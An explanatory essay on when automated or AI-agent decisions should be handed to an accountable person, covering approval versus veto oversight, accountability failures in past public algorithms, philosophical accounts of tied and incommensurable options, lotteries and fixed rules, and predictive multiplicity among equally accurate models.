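# When automated decisions should go to an accountable person: tied options, legal and contractual duties, and risks that cannot be estimated

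## What it means to hand a decision to an accountable person

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make choices that people would otherwise make, such as whether to grant a loan, which job applicants to interview or which supplier to buy from. The software may follow fixed rules or compute a score from past data. It may also be an AI agent, a program built on a language model that plans a task in several steps, uses other software and acts on the result with little supervision. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier.

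An organisation that automates decisions has to settle which ones a person should still make. Handing a decision over (engineers also say "deferring" or "escalating") means stopping the automated process before it decides and passing the decision to a person. The familiar reason is that the software might make a mistake. Three other reasons can apply even when the software works as intended: several options may be equally valid under the standards in force, the decision may change someone's legal or contractual duties, or nobody may be able to estimate responsibly how likely things are to go wrong.

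### From input to action

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed an influential model of automation that sorts the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different extent.

A purchasing agent that buys valves for a manufacturer, for example, goes through all four. It reads stock levels and suppliers' quotes, turns them into scores for price and quality, selects a supplier, then signs and sends the order. Companies already automate much of this. *Flowr* (2026) describes an agent for supermarket chains that weighs suppliers on quality history, delivery reliability and price, and drafts purchase orders for a person to approve. Liang and Xu note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small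 contracts with thousands of suppliers.

The manufacturer's agent has narrowed the choice to two valve suppliers. One charges less, while the other's valves fail less often, and both meet the company's written specification. The agent has the credentials to sign the order without asking anyone. Either supplier's valves would travel by a shipping route so new that nobody has a record of delays or losses on it.

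A person could step in at any point between the quotes and the signature, and the timing affects how much they can change. If a buyer corrects a wrong quote at the start, everything that follows from it changes too. A buyer who sees only the finished order can approve or reject it, and may never learn which suppliers the agent dropped.

### Where a person can enter

A person is most involved when they decide every case and use the software's output as advice, as a judge does when consulting a risk score before deciding on parole. Under an approval rule, the software prepares the decision and a person must approve it before anything happens. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, call a system of this sort a "prepare-and-approve" agent. A monitor watches the process as it runs and can stop it. A reviewer looks at decisions afterwards, perhaps through a weekly sample of the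 logs.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) puts the important boundary between approval and monitoring. Under an approval requirement, no decision is made without the person's contribution, whereas under a power of veto, the process runs to its end unless somebody intervenes. The usual phrases for these are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but people use them so loosely that "in the loop" can cover both a worker who labels training data and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The difference is clearest when the person does nothing. If the purchasing manager is on holiday, an order that needs approval waits, but one that is only subject to veto goes out.

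What a reviewer can change depends on when the review happens. Baum and Laux count a batch review before release as real-time oversight with a delay, because the reviewer can still alter the decisions in the batch. A review of last week's orders can only alter future ones. People can also set a spending cap or a list of approved suppliers in advance, which gives them some control over thousands of decisions they will never see but does not amount to approving any one of them. Similarly, a manager who asks an agent to buy valves has not thereby agreed to a new shipping route. According to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, someone who approves an agent's objective at the start may not have approved the tools, messages and transactions that follow.

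Handing over a decision combines these arrangements. The process normally runs alone, but some feature of a particular case sends it to a gate. For example, Koch and Wellbrock's "standard-case" agent executes narrowly defined cases itself and escalates every deviation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system can detect high uncertainty and continue anyway if it has no explicit mechanism for deferring.

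### What makes a person accountable

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision", and then call this definition misleading. An accountable person needs more than involvement. They need the authority to decide differently from the software, the information to judge the case and enough time to use it, and they must answer for the result. Someone who lacks any of these is involved in the decision but does not really make it.

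Other lists group the requirements slightly differently. The EDPS, following work by Sterz and colleagues, asks for a means to intervene, access to relevant information, agency and "fitting intentions", and treats time as something the employer must provide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds competence and a clear understanding of the role. Competence can be counted as part of information, since facts are of little use to someone who cannot interpret them.

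In 2020, the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to EDPS, the group lacked the authority to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. In the Basque Country, overseers lacked information. Courts there use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner, but judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its output. Without that training, a judge who signs a decision has little basis for disagreeing with the score.

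Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could formally override it, but their excessive workloads left them short of time, and they had no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides, so advisers had less authority in practice than the rules gave them.

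Accountability can fail because nobody is responsible for a decision, or because the people responsible are judged on the wrong thing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses a ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, where no identifiable person was effectively responsible when someone was denied food. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their performance targets put the number issued ahead of accuracy.

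The reverse arrangement, in which a person has blame without power, may be worse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. *Humanwashing* (2026) repeats the harsher charge that human oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the damage.

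This depends mostly on working conditions that an outsider could inspect. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers whether operators can halt the whole system without risk of reprisal, whether each has a maximum workload per shift, and whether the organisation records and analyses every override. European data protection law has its own tests of whether human involvement is meaningful. For the valve order, the purchasing manager could qualify if they saw both quotes and the missing shipping record, were free to refuse, had an hour to decide rather than ten seconds, and expected to explain the choice to the finance director. A clerk who has to clear three hundred orders before five o'clock would not qualify, even if the job description includes human review.

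### Three grounds for handing over

Gaube and colleagues use "handover" for when a person takes over because the AI system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. In this account, there is a right answer and the person's job is to get closer to it. Ties, legal commitments and unknown risks all fit this account poorly, but in different ways.

In a tie there may be no error to correct. A tie is a choice in which no available option is better than all the others by the standards that apply. The two valve suppliers tie if nothing in the company's policy fixes how much money a lower failure rate is worth. The agent can still produce a winner. Suppose the cheaper supplier scores 9 for price and 6 for quality, and its rival scores 6 and 9, so that with equal weights both come to 7.5. If a programmer sets the weight on price at 55%, the cheaper supplier wins by 7.65 to 7.35, and at 45%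 the rival wins by the same margin. The arithmetic is correct each time, but the programmer has decided the purchase by choosing the weight, perhaps without noticing.

The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, proposes that designers build machines to recognise one important class of such cases, in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good either, and to bring in a person there. But Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents that work by optimising several objectives cannot identify these cases. The person's job is also unusual, because there is no mistake to fix. The manager who picks the reliable valves has taken a position on what the company cares about, and can be asked to defend it. Crootof and colleagues list nine kinds of role for a human in the loop, including correcting errors, supplying a justification and bearing accountability.

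With a legal or contractual commitment, the question is who may decide. When the agent signs, the manufacturer takes on a duty to pay, so the company may want someone else to choose the supplier even if the agent would choose well. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a similar purchase, in which a procurement agent intends to send a $45,000 order to a verified supplier. Its rules flag the order as irreversible and above a $10,000 limit, so the agent suspends it and sends a structured message to the supply chain manager, who reviews and approves the order. Nothing was wrong with the order, but the approval mattered because the manager was entitled to make the commitment. In a companion scenario, an agent about to contact an unverified supplier switches to a verified one and proceeds without help, because a rule determines what it should do.

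A spending limit is a crude test of whether a contractual commitment needs a person's approval. A $9,000 order with a five-year exclusivity clause would fall under the limit but bind the company far more tightly than a single large purchase. The consultancy Deloitte warns that an agent negotiating terms could expose the business to unfavourable commitments, and suggests that lawyers help set approval thresholds in advance.

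Expected loss is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its cost, so it cannot be calculated reliably when nobody can estimate the risk. Suppose the order is worth $15,000 to the manufacturer before any allowance for delay, and a late delivery would stop production at a cost of $200,000. The order makes sense if the chance of delay is 2%, because the expected loss is $4,000, but not if the chance is 20%, which raises the expected loss to $40,000. Past shipments would show which probability is closer to the truth on an established route, but on the new one the agent can produce a precise figure without any evidence for it.

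The manager cannot estimate the delay any better, but can decide whether the company should accept a risk of unknown size, buy insurance, send a trial shipment or wait. Chang would allow a machine more freedom here than in a hard choice. She argues that when it faces two highly uncertain options, it may as well flip a coin. That seems right for choosing between the two suppliers, whose valves would take the same route. But her argument does not apply to whether to place the order at all, because the company knows much more about what happens if it keeps its money.

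The grounds also need different remedies. A year of shipping records would supply the missing probability for the route, but it would not break the tie or settle who has authority to sign. A written policy on how much to pay for reliability would break the tie, but the route's risk would still be unknown. The right person may also differ, since the employee who can set purchasing priorities cannot always bind the company or accept a large loss on its behalf.

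By contrast, an agent that lacks a fact need not hand over the decision. Wang and colleagues study a setting in which several purchasing agents share one manager, and an agent may lack a specification such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The agent can search earlier orders or ask the manager. If it asks, the manager supplies the fact and the agent carries on.

Existing guidance covers the three grounds unevenly. Koch and Wellbrock, writing for small and medium-sized companies, list legal commitments and highly uncertain strategic decisions among the unsuitable places to start using agents, but they don't list ties. The IMDA, Singapore's government agency for the digital economy, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Sorting decisions by how much damage they can do is sensible, but it can miss ties, because options can be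 tied even when a purchase is cheap and reversible.

### The cost of asking

The main objection to handing decisions to a person is that people are slow, expensive and sometimes less accurate than the software. Wang and colleagues treat human attention as the scarce resource. Each question from an agent interrupts the person and takes time to answer, while other questions wait. They describe two coding agents waiting for the same developer. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether a coupon and a loyalty discount can be combined. Better coordination helps but doesn't eliminate the queue. In their simulations, a policy that accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

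On accuracy, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and that an automated mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. As Anthropic points out, most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Liang and Xu's results on negotiation also favour automation. Across 9,840 negotiations between AI models, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, and the strongest tier in 0.0%. For the weaker models, Liang and Xu recommend an automated profit check.

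Software can test for both a dangerous command and a negative profit. Neither study measured whether a person should break a tie, make a commitment or accept a risk that nobody can quantify, so the objection does not automatically apply to those cases. It is still relevant, because an overloaded manager may approve tied orders as habitually as any others. Crootof and colleagues also warn of hybrid systems in which "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed". The purchasing manager, for example, might spend two days on a choice that the agent could have made in a second, and find that the cheaper quote had expired. The EDPS checklist says that a system which needs frequent human intervention to function correctly should not be in production until its makers have fixed it. The value of handing decisions to a person therefore depends largely on how often the three grounds arise and what people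 do with the decisions they receive.

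## Options that are equal, incomparable or on a par

The two valve suppliers tie because the manufacturer has never settled how much money a lower failure rate is worth. A buyer who calls a choice a tie may instead mean that the options are equally good, that they cannot be compared, or that one is better but the buyer does not know which. These cases look alike because the buyer hesitates in all of them, but they call for different responses. More research will settle some, and a coin toss is enough for others. Philosophers disagree about whether any of them needs a person to decide.

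### Four cases that look like ties

Two options are equal when neither is better and either could replace the other without gain or loss. Two boxes of the same valve at the same price are equal. Two different contracts could also be equal if money is all that matters and both save exactly $5,000.

Options are incomparable when they cannot be compared overall by the standard that matters. A famous possible example is the student in an essay by Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to look after his mother. According to Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017), Sartre held that no reasons existed before the choice that could favour either side.

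Options on a par can be compared. Chang explains parity in terms of the difference in value between two options. If the difference favours one option, that option is better, and if the difference is zero, they are equal. Options on a par differ in value, but the difference favours neither. She thinks this can happen when options are very different in kind but roughly similar in overall value. Two student essays might both deserve a B, although one is original but poorly developed and the other is well written but only repeats the lectures. Chang concedes that these conditions need more detail before anyone could apply them to every case, and a programmer would need that detail.

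In a case of ignorance, one option is better but the person choosing does not know which. This is not strictly a tie, although it may well be the most common reason people call something a tie.

Here, "incommensurable" describes two options when neither is better and they are not equal, so it covers both incomparable options and options on a par. Chang uses the word more narrowly, for values that have no common unit of measurement, and points out that choices between such values can be easy. For example, no common unit measures both apple pie and a lifetime achievement, but the achievement clearly adds more to a life.

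### The small improvement test

Philosophers tell equal options from incommensurable ones with a thought experiment. Chang's version concerns a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where all that matters is which tastes better to you at the moment. For any two options A and B, the argument runs as follows:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
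3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equal, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts step 3, so A and B are not equal.
5. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B or equal to B.

In the dessert example, A+ is the pie with whipped cream. You like it more than plain pie, but you may still not prefer it to the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet had tasted equally good, adding cream would have made the pie better than the sorbet. The standard has to stay the same, so putting a ten-dollar note under the pie would prove nothing about taste. Chang traces the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa in 1974.

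The test rules out only equality. A buyer who has no idea which supplier's valves last longer will probably still be undecided after a 1% discount, so ignorance can produce the same answers as parity. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests telling them apart by asking whether the choice would still be difficult if we knew everything relevant to it. If it would not, the buyer needs information.

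Chang says the appropriate response depends on whether the options are equal, incomparable or on a par. She describes these responses partly in *Hard Choices* and partly in her later essay on putting a human in the loop.

| Case | Would a small improvement settle it? | Response that Chang considers fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Yes | Pick either, for example with a coin |
| Incomparable | No | Select one without a reason, since rational choice does not apply |
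| On a par | No | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Ignorance | Not reliably | A coin flip is permissible while the uncertainty lasts |

### What a single score leaves out

The purchasing agent chooses by a weighted score of price and reliability, with weights that sum to 1. Suppose supplier A scores 0.8 on price and 0.5 on reliability, and supplier B scores 0.5 on price and 0.8 on reliability. The company's managers agree that the weight on price should be between 0.4 and 0.6, and that no figure in this range is more correct than the others. The table also includes an improved offer from A that raises its price score to 0.82.

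| Weight on price | A | A with the improved price | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.660 | 0.650 |
| 0.6 | 0.680 | 0.692 | 0.620 |

B wins at a weight of 0.4 and A wins at 0.6, whether or not A offers a tiny discount. An agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 scores the suppliers exactly equal before the discount and buys from A after it. The managers would still be undecided, so the agent has settled a question that they regard as open.

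Choosing the weight more carefully would not solve this. Either two scores are equal or one is higher. If neither supplier is better, their scores must be equal, so any improvement to A would put its score above B's. But when options are incommensurable, a small improvement does not settle the choice. This problem remains however the scores are calculated, as long as each option gets a single number. Scoring assumes that for every pair of options, one is better or the two are equal, an assumption decision theorists call completeness.

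Goodman extends the point to machine learning. Training a model requires an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number. Goodman concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices, meaning choices between options on a par. Wang replies that Goodman discusses only two kinds of machine learning and overlooks the more general structure of optimisation. The arithmetic supports a narrower claim than Goodman's, that a single score cannot represent two options as on a par. A system that keeps several scores separate might be able to.

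These weights already determine consequential choices. Wang describes the planning software of a self-driving car, which picks a path by minimising a weighted sum that includes safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. Wang says nobody claims that the results are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

A designer could avoid weights by computing a Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one goal without loss on another. A and B are both on the front, but so are options that no manager would choose, such as a supplier C that scores 0.85 on price and 0.1 on reliability. C is on the front because no other supplier beats its price, even though it loses to both A and B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

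It cannot separate equality from incommensurability either. Wang gives the example of a shopper choosing between two bundles, one with three apples and four oranges and the other with one apple and seven oranges. Each bundle has more of one fruit, so both are on the front, whether the shopper is exactly indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable.

Pareto fronts are still useful for discarding bad options. In a study that Wang discusses, researchers simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States and recorded total deaths, transport distance and regional differences in access. They identified the policies that were worse than some alternative in every respect that mattered, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

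### Comparing several sets of weights

If the managers accept a range of weights, the agent can check the whole range. This is roughly the idea behind a model by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, which Wang adopts. They hold that more than one ranking of the same options can be permissible, and they compare these rankings to jurors inside one person's head. Option A is better than B if every permissible ranking puts A first, and the two are incommensurable if some rankings put A first and others put B first.

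Wang turns this into a design he calls an ensemble. The agent contains several scoring models with slightly different weights, and it treats an option as better only if all of them score it higher. For the valves, one model might give price a weight of 0.4 and another 0.6. They rank different suppliers first, so the agent reports a hard choice. The rankings still differ after A's discount, as the small improvement test requires. A's price score would have to rise above 0.95 before both models ranked A first.

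Wang has not built the ensemble, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. For a weighted sum of two criteria, it would add almost no time or expense, because the difference between two suppliers' scores changes linearly with the weight, so checking both ends of the weight's range is enough. An ensemble of large neural networks would add much more.

Setting the range of permitted weights is harder. If the company decides that price must count for at least 0.52, A wins at every permitted weight and the tie disappears. Choosing the limits is therefore a value judgement too, and someone with the authority to make it should set them.

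The reason for using a range of weights also matters. Engineers sometimes test a range because they believe one weight is correct but don't know which. Wang's ensemble is based on the assumption that no single weight is correct. The two programs could produce identical outputs, but more research might narrow the engineers' range. The agent cannot distinguish the two cases unless its designers record why they chose the range.

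One way to find the range is to show buyers many pairs of offers and ask which they prefer. Flanigan and Si explain in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) how forced answers can mislead. In their model, each person has several priorities, which may conflict. A person choosing between saving a thousand strangers and saving their own mother has strong priorities on both sides, while someone choosing between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag has no priority at stake. If the survey forces a choice, both answers look like preferences.

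In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. The simulations partly address this concern, because even a single "can't decide" button that mixed conflict with indifference helped. But the company would not know which of the two a buyer meant, so someone would have to follow up.

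Wang accepts that an agent built on an advanced language model can say that a choice is hard and can analyse both sides well, but he regards its answer as, at best, a prediction of how people tend to respond. He also rejects the popular shortcut of treating an even split in the model's probabilities as a sign of a hard choice, because a 50/50 split can also come from missing information or from two options that are exactly as good as each other.

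### Chang's argument for human decisions

Detecting a hard choice does not establish that a person should make it. Chang's argument for that further step can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of the choices that people delegate to machines are between options on a par.
2. When options are on a par, the reasons that the world supplies do not favour either one, and nothing about how the options compare makes it permissible to flip a coin.
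3. A person can settle such a choice by committing to some feature of one option, which creates a new reason to choose it.
4. A machine can predict a person's commitment but cannot make it for them.
5. A machine that chooses for people should remain aligned with their values, including values that they form by committing.
6. Therefore the machine should recognise these choices, stop and wait for a person.

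The third step is unusual. Suppose that law and philosophy are on a par as careers for you. According to *Hard Choices*, you can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and so give yourself a new reason to choose it. You may then have most reason to become a philosopher, while someone in the same position who commits to financial security may have most reason to become a lawyer. Unlike a promise, this kind of commitment does not need anyone else's acceptance, and you can withdraw it later.

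The fourth premise appears in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* (Cheng, 2025), a summary of a lecture Chang gave in Oxford. Chang supports the fifth with an analogy in *Ruth Chang*, an interview in Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell. Well-meaning parents might choose a good career, spouse and city for their child, but the child would then become the person the parents wanted. Chang thinks a machine that forces a ranking on options that are on a par distorts people's values in a similar way, and does so at scale.

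The second premise is weaker than it looks. *Hard Choices* also allows people to "drift", or choose an option without committing to it, perhaps because it is the easiest path. Chang calls both drifting and committing rational responses. If a buyer may rationally drift towards the usual supplier, it is unclear why an agent should not be allowed to select that supplier for the buyer. In the Cherwell interview, Chang says that drifting "would be a shame", which is a much milder criticism than calling it irrational.

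Goodman is harsher, citing Hannah Arendt's criticism of people who went along with the Nazis without conviction. But going along with the Nazis was plainly worse than refusing, so the example is weak evidence about choices between options on a par.

Chang's prohibition on coin flips is also limited. She says that flipping is never *intrinsically* permissible when options are on a par, meaning that the way the options relate to each other never justifies it. She contrasts this with extrinsic considerations such as saving time. An organisation could therefore accept her premise and still break ties automatically because it has too many of them, or because people who want the same thing deserve an equal chance.

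The fourth premise may be true without having the consequence Chang wants. If the purchasing manager has already committed the company to reliability, the agent can act on that commitment without making one of its own. A person has to be involved at some point, but not necessarily in every case.

It is also unclear whose commitment should count. Chang developed her account for a person choosing by their own values, whereas a hiring system affects applicants who have no say in how it works. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) apply parity to groups of stakeholders with different interests and different amounts of power, and argue that hard choices then become political. They also distinguish uncertainty about norms, which a system might reduce by learning, from indeterminacy, where no agreed standard exists yet. More data about past behaviour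 cannot supply that missing standard, so they want channels through which the affected people can influence the design.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) offers a more formal argument for deferring that does not rely on commitments. It models a machine that can defer to a human and that may find some options incomparable. If the human is rational, deferring is never dominated, which means roughly that no other action is sure to be better. If the human makes mistakes, deferring is always dominated when the machine has no uncertainty. When the machine is uncertain, whether deferring is dominated depends on the case. Most workplaces are in this last situation, so the result does not support a general rule of deferring.

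### Whether hard choices hide ignorance

Some philosophers think every hard choice has a right answer that we don't know. Wang calls this a minority position. If it is correct, no options are on a par, so Chang's first premise is false. By Chang's own account, it would then be permissible to flip a coin when nobody can discover the answer.

*Hard Choices* offers two replies. The first is that people have authority over some matters, such as what tastes better to them now. If you have tried two desserts, there is no hidden fact left to find, but the choice between them can still be hard. The same applies to more serious choices, such as one between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. The second reply is that people need only practical certainty to act, not knowledge, and that practical certainty takes more confidence when more is at stake. You might be sure enough that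 you turned off the kitchen lights to carry on to work, but you would want to be much surer that you had not left a baby in the car. Chang argues that someone can likewise be sure enough that two options are not equal and that neither is better.

The dessert reply works less well for organisations, because a purchasing manager has no special authority on how often a valve fails or what a failure costs. Suppose the cheaper supplier saves $4,000 a year, but its valves fail two more times a year than its rival's, and each failure costs $3,000 in lost production. The extra failures cost $6,000, so the reliable supplier is better by $2,000 a year, and a manager who called the two tied would be mistaken.

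Now suppose that a failure also exposes a worker to a small risk of burns. The company can look up the medical costs, but it can't look up how much profit to give up for a safer workplace. Someone who believes that hard choices have hidden right answers would say that a correct exchange rate between profit and safety still exists. But the agent has no better access to that rate than the manager does, and whoever sets it will have to defend it to the workers. The dispute over hidden answers therefore affects whether a coin flip would be rational more than it affects who should set the policy. It does show that an organisation should look for missing facts before sending a supposed hard choice to a manager.

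### Speed, volume and trivial choices

Wang accepts that hard choices are real but denies that people should always make them. A self-driving car may face many hard choices in a single journey, and handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and create serious danger. He expects the same problem in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military systems. He adds that older software has made choices for people for decades without accounting for incommensurability, and that people seem content with it. He thinks the problem is more pressing with AI because designers often give it more general tasks and less direct supervision. He recommends focusing on settings where agents choose neither very often nor very fast.

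Chang's account makes the volume problem worse, because on her view a hard choice need not be important. *Hard Choices* gives hairstyles, desserts and toaster ovens as possible examples. Suppose a purchasing agent makes 2,000 choices a week and 5% of them are between incommensurable options. A manager who spent six minutes on each of these 100 choices would need ten hours a week, and many would concern things like the design of a mug. In the Cherwell interview, Chang acknowledges that redesigning AI to recognise hard choices will be expensive but considers it necessary.

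Wang would let the agent pick the mug. His example is a holiday in either Lisbon, which is cheaper, or Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. He thinks an arbitrary choice between them is entirely appropriate, and he expects Chang to find flipping a coin at least slightly impermissible. For organisations, Wang's view is more convincing. Few companies express their values through their choice of mugs, whereas choosing a hairstyle may, as Chang suggests, help to make you who you are. If nobody would ask the manager to justify the choice later, an accountable person has little to do.

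### A person, a lottery or a rule fixed in advance

When a tie does matter, an organisation can send each case to a person, draw lots, or have someone adopt a rule for the software to apply.

The case for lotteries comes from the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies this account to software. Broome holds that a person has a claim to a good when fairness gives a reason for them to receive it, such as need, merit or desert. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them without a lottery overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which is the next best thing to the kidney itself. He also argues that a slightly weaker claim should still count for something, so he proposes lotteries that give people with stronger claims better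 odds.

Jain and colleagues turn this into a lottery in which each person's chance is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of all claims. If three applicants for one training place have claims of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their chances are 45%, 40% and 15%. Always choosing the applicant with the strongest claim would give the other two no chance, and a lottery with equal chances would ignore the differences between their claims.

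A lottery can also protect people from being rejected everywhere at once. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring tools. If five employers rely on the same ranking, an applicant just below the cut-off may be rejected by all five. If each employer instead gave that applicant an independent 20% chance of selection, the probability of five rejections would be about 33%.

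But a weighted lottery needs a number for the strength of each claim, and incommensurable claims have no such number. Giving everyone in a tie an equal chance can go wrong too. Suppose Ana and Ben are on a par for a job, and Cara is exactly like Ana except that she has slightly more experience. Cara is a stronger candidate than Ana but may still be on a par with Ben. An equal draw among the three gives Cara no credit for her extra experience, while leaving Ana out gives her no chance even though she is on a par with Ben. Somebody therefore has to decide who enters the draw and at what odds.

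Broome's reasoning also applies only where people have claims. A valve supplier is not normally owed a private company's order, so the manufacturer has no fairness reason to draw lots, though a lottery might still save time. Randomising also partly releases the chooser from accountability for the result, as Wang notes. An organisation can limit this by naming the person who decided to use a lottery and who must explain that decision to the people who lose.

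A rule fixed in advance suits choices that recur. The manufacturer could decide that on critical production lines, price counts for 0.4 and reliability for 0.6. The agent would then buy from B every time the same offers came up. The manager would make this decision once, with time to think, and the finance director could inspect and challenge it.

For some hard choices, a general rule is the only workable answer. Goodman's main example is how to define fairness in a hiring algorithm. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 50 jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. One definition requires qualified men and qualified women to have the same chance of selection, which leads to hiring 30 men and 20 women. Another requires all men and all women to have the same chance, which leads to hiring 25 of each, so about 42% of qualified men get a job compared with 62.5% of qualified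 women.

Goodman argues that such definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one of them. One definition might still be better for a particular purpose, so the conflict between them does not prove that they are on a par. But if they are, a committee has to choose one for the whole process rather than applicant by applicant, and the software can then apply it.

Flanigan and Si describe a related weakness of deciding case by case. Some priorities, such as avoiding disproportionate harm to a protected group, concern the whole pattern of decisions. A committee settling twenty ties between a man and a woman might have a respectable reason for choosing the man each time. A reviewer would see the problem only by looking at all twenty decisions together.

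Rules have the opposite weakness, because people write them before seeing the cases. A weighting of price against reliability that made sense for buying valves may be absurd when a supplier turns out to use forced labour, which neither score reflects. A rule can also stay in force after people change their minds about what matters.

*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project led by Chang that combines individual decisions with rules. In recruitment, the system would flag a hard choice to the hiring committee, whose members would clarify which values mattered most. Their answer would settle the case and change how the algorithm treats later ones. This would reduce handovers over time but give the committee's early decisions a great deal of influence. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it cannot yet show how the approach would work in a busy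 personnel department.

### Which ties need a person

An accountable person needs to settle a tie when the available facts cannot settle it, the permitted weights give different answers, and the choice would set a priority that the organisation has not adopted and might have to defend. This holds whether the options are on a par or incomparable, because in both cases whoever chooses acts on a view about what matters more.

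The first valve order for a critical production line meets these conditions. The purchasing manager should see both offers, choose one, and record the reason as a rule the agent can apply. The agent can then follow that rule for later orders with the same trade-off, without another handover. If an offer raises a consideration the rule does not cover, such as forced labour, the agent should return the decision to the manager.

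A decision doesn't need to go to a person if the options are equal, the choice is trivial, or a few more facts would settle an apparent tie. When decisions come too fast to hand over, as in driving, people have to set the trade-offs beforehand and review the pattern of decisions afterwards.

When people compete for something scarce and their claims are equal or incommensurable, a lottery may be fairer than a manager's preference. An accountable person should still decide who enters and at what odds, before knowing which applicants will benefit.

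## Equally accurate models that disagree about one person

Ties also arise between predictive models. Suppose a lender trains two models to predict who will repay a loan, and each is correct for 90% of past applicants. Despite their equal accuracy, one may approve an applicant whom the other would reject. Predictive multiplicity means that several models with similar overall accuracy give different predictions for the same case. An application can therefore fail only because of which model the lender happened to train.

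The applicant's case usually has a right answer, since the person eventually either repays or doesn't. The lender doesn't know that answer but might learn it from more information about the applicant. But no amount of information about one applicant would be enough for the lender to determine which model to use for everyone.

### Why equally accurate models disagree

For any model that makes mistakes, there could be an equally accurate one that makes them about different people. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ten people and an error rate of 10%. Each model misclassifies one person, so ten equally accurate models can each misclassify a different person.

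With unlimited data, a single best model would exist. But developers have limited data, and they must also choose which records to train on, which features to include, how complex to make the model and which random numbers to start training from. Reasonable developers choose differently and end up with different models. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime.

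Two models' error rates limit how often they can disagree. Suppose the lender's two models each give a yes or no for 1,000 applicants, and each is wrong about 100 of them. When both are wrong about someone, they give the same wrong answer, because only two answers exist. They therefore disagree only about people whom exactly one of them misjudges. If both misjudge the same *k* people, then:

number of disagreements = (100 − *k*) + (100 − *k*) = 200 − 2*k*

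If the models make the same 100 mistakes, they never disagree, so comparing them would reveal none of those mistakes. If they share 40 mistakes, they disagree about 120 people, and if they share none, they disagree about 200 people. The lender cannot work out from the accuracy figures alone how many mistakes the models share.

### Three measures of disagreement

To measure disagreement, a developer first needs a set of comparable models. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, include every model whose accuracy falls within a chosen margin of the best one. Suppose the set contains *K* models, of which *n*₁ output yes for a particular person and *n*₀ output no.

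The **conflict ratio** is the share of models in the minority:

conflict ratio = min(*n*₁, *n*₀) / *K*

It runs from 0, when the models are unanimous, to 0.5, when they split evenly.

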